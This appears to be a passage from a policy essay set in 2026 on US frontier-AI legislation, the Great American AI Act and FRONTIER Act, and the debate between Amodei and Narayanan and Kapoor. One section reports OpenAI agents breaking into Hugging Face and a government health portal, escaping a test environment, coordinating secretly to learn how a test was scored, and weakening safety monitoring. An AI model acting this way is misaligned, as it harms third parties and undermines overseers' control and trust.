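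They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before anyone has shown the activity to be harmful, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these conditions it meets, the stronger the justification has to be.

Their main argument against such interventions is practical. Keeping nuclear weapons scarce has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, and it was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep an AI capability scarce, a government would have to restrict models that anyone can download, then paid access to the others, and eventually decide which models companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who favour restrictions to say where they would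 stop. They note that the American government once tried to limit encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Officials and courts later undid the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience. Automated tools that anyone could download have outperformed people at finding software flaws for years, and defenders gained most because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions are painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and AI will put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also grant that restricting access to advanced models might help for a short time. Their position on disclosure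 has not changed. They name transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both sides accept, and complain that the federal government has yet to act on them.

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion about restrictions. In his view Mythos proved that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance, with biological risks perhaps soon to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his essay on 10 June under a headline that captured the change. Amodei now wanted governments to treat the most powerful models as they treat new aircraft, with a requirement to pass safety tests. Under his plan:

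- Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block a model's release, or reverse it, if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would guard against political favouritism.
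- Developers would have to protect their model weights from theft and promptly report safety incidents in the same four areas.

Amodei presented this as the second stage of what he had always planned for disclosure. Events did follow roughly the sequence he described, but he learned about Mythos because his own company built it, and the disclosure laws visibly contributed little.

Amodei's plan is partly extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. It would go through Congress rather than bypass normal lawmaking, but it would burden toolmakers for what criminals might do with their tools, at least for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The objection about burdening innocent people is much weaker when a company loses control of its own model, because the company is responsible. The May essay is about misuse and says little about that case, which became much more important in July.

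The disagreement over misuse is largely about what a few months' delay is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if restrictions buy only a few months, the priority should be stronger defences. Someone could accept this and still want the restrictions, to give defenders those months to work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws so that people can fix them, offers some evidence on how quickly defenders can move. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 listed as reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). That is a repair rate of about 4%, though the ledger may be missing some repairs.

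Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this figure as evidence that society underinvests in repairs, a problem that no limit on AI models would fix, while Amodei could cite it as evidence that attackers may get similar models long before defenders finish the repairs. It would be more useful to know how many of the unrepaired flaws matter, but neither side has published that number.

### A national standard in exchange for the state laws

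On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's abilities had led her to join him.

The draft went well beyond disclosure. Large developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). They would also have had to hire private "independent verification organisations", licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to judge whether their safety frameworks reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft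 authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its current $15 million. State attorneys general could have seen the confidential material and helped enforce the law.

In return, the states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how companies develop AI models. They would have kept their laws on how people use AI, along with general laws such as those on privacy and civil rights. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the language could override all three.

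The federal draft was stronger than state laws on some provisions and weaker on others. It would have required outside verification nationwide, which California does not. But its penalty was $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, while New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders $3 million. Safety advocates criticized the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted one group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie objected on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation that it would freeze state laws on how companies develop AI.

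How much a three-year override matters also depends on how soon AI transforms society. If that takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, states would lose little by waiting until 2029. If it happens much sooner, as Amodei forecasts, the override would last through the whole period when new rules might matter most.

The draft's history is an argument for leaving the states free to act. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that the draft built on the outside audits in the Illinois bill. The Illinois legislature had passed that bill shortly before. A federal override of state laws passed a year earlier would have prevented the experiment the federal sponsors borrowed from.

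Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the central part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, called that pace fast for Congress on any subject. The bill keeps the published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and sets duties according to a developer's size.

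The bill's sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it in a joint announcement, the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it would spare smaller companies red tape. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week, and that such incidents should not be kept secret. Franklin and Subramanyam would probably disagree about most other AI bills. Their support for this one is a good example of what Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement.

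The override was also narrower, covering only the catastrophic risks that the federal law addressed and leaving states in charge of child safety, privacy and consumer protection. That was enough for Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, which now backs the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

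However, the narrower override still applies to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because all three are about catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still opposed the override and added that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Someone who values the state laws mainly for the disclosure they require might still accept the exchange, because the federal version would require more, but anyone who values them because states can strengthen them quickly should refuse it.

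### What the OpenAI incidents revealed, and how

Houchin evidently meant OpenAI's system. During a cybersecurity test in July, a large group of the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month OpenAI described two more, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

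Nearly all of this reached the public through OpenAI's own statements or through METR, whose study of the agents' reasoning presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation. There is no sign that a disclosure law produced any of it. The EU's rules did not prompt OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident in May. An OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's health portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

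Still, it is too early to conclude that the laws failed. OpenAI may have reported some of these incidents in confidence to California's Office of Emergency Services, whose first summary is not due until January 2027. It is also unclear what the company had to report. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and lawyers could dispute whether a cybersecurity test counts as such a test. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect.

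The voluntary disclosures had two weaknesses that a better law could fix. Many arrived months after the events, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether the 19 it published are a large share of the total. Other developers may have had as many incidents but looked less carefully or disclosed less, so ranking companies by the number of failures they admitted would penalise the more candid ones.

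OpenAI soon had a reason to regret its openness. On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). SB 53 doesn't define how good a company's safeguards have to be, so the state has asked a court to decide, after the damage was done, whether OpenAI's were adequate.

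A lawsuit of this kind might make developers more careful. It might also lead them to publish less about their failures, especially those no law requires them to disclose. The public record would then get worse just as more people were starting to rely on it. This risk is the best practical argument from 2026 for making incident reports mandatory.

The incidents influenced Congress within weeks. Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include new language on containing AI systems and pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

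### From testing models to slowing them down

By September, senators were discussing something much stronger than disclosure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters learned from two Senate aides and other people close to the talks. Developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were Ted Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

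They had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz cited catastrophic biological and nuclear threats but left out loss of control, the danger the summer's incidents had illustrated.

In the same month Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, governments and industry to work together on the speed of AI development, and the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Praising an essay commits a company to very little, but the response was quite a change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

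Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and concluded that companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. He noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The Trump administration had little interest in new duties, although in June the president had signed an executive order giving the government a somewhat larger role in overseeing powerful models, mostly for national security. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings in September met political intransigence in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, thought that safety was up to the developers and that concern about AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

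On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord gives optimists who dislike regulation an alternative to a transparency mandate. But companies can back out of it, the same defect that led Anthropic to ask for a mandate in 2025.

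Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. He proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The government could block risky training as well as releases. After building a much stronger model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei rejected a general pause, partly because he feared authoritarian states would get ahead. He said Anthropic had already started working with embedded evaluators.

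The proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry had shaped the rules for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

Karpf and Sacks want opposite things from government, but they distrust Amodei for overlapping reasons, and their suspicion deserves an answer. Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require of its competitors, as was also true of its 2025 proposal. A compulsory wait is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would apply first to whichever company was ahead, and by Karpf's account that was Anthropic. But if every large developer had to wait, the leader could slow down without losing its lead. Legislators can reduce the problem by having someone other than Anthropic choose the thresholds and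 run the tests.

### Which parts of the agreement lasted

Support for disclosure held up well. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated theirs in May. In June, Anthropic asked for stronger rules that would keep the published frameworks and test results and add regular reports on each company's overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the outline it released with Amodei's essay, also says any override of state law should be "surgical". The FRONTIER Act would require disclosure nationwide. The accord is the main reason for caution, since it shows that the people in charge of federal policy are content for companies to promise openness without any legal duty.

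Since their joint proposal of 2024, Kokotajlo has also called for independent audits, while Ball now works for OpenAI. Neither has done anything inconsistent with the four measures they proposed together, but those measures no longer cover most of what Congress is discussing.

The camps did not agree on what should follow disclosure. Amodei wants a government that can stop a release, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such powers will grow and achieve little. Outside audits come closest to a shared next step, since both name them, as do the Illinois law, the House bills and the White House accord. But the word covers very different arrangements:

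| Source | What the outside examiners do | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Check whether the company obeys the law and its own framework | The attorney general can seek fines |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Also judge whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level | Fines or court orders if the company doesn't comply |
| Amodei's June plan | Test the model itself for four dangers | The government can block or reverse the release |
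| White House accord | Audit under voluntary commitments | No legal penalty |

An optimist could accept an Illinois audit as an extension of disclosure, because it leaves the company free to choose its own safety practices. Under the June draft, a private firm would decide what level of risk was acceptable, and under Amodei's plan an audit would effectively be part of a licensing system. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas warned that people can mistake a shared word for a shared policy. That mistake is now more likely with "auditing" than with "transparency", because legislators have already specified in some detail what transparency requires.

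Neither camp changed its beliefs about the risk much. Narayanan and Kapoor took the new cyber capabilities seriously and saw them as a reason to do more of what they already recommended. Amodei changed his policy a great deal, but he says he had long suspected that AI would reach this point within a few years. Mythos persuaded him that the danger was now specific enough to regulate and visible enough for legislators to notice.

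People outside the two camps changed more. Trahan had not supported Obernolte's bill until Mythos appeared. In September 2025 Cruz proposed suspending rules for AI companies, and a year later he was negotiating a bill that could stop them from releasing a model. He wanted to override state laws both times, and may have just decided to offer more in exchange. Even so, their behaviour fits the earlier calculation, in which a warning changes an undecided legislator's choice but not a confident optimist's. In this case, a company voluntarily gave the warning about a model it had chosen not to release.
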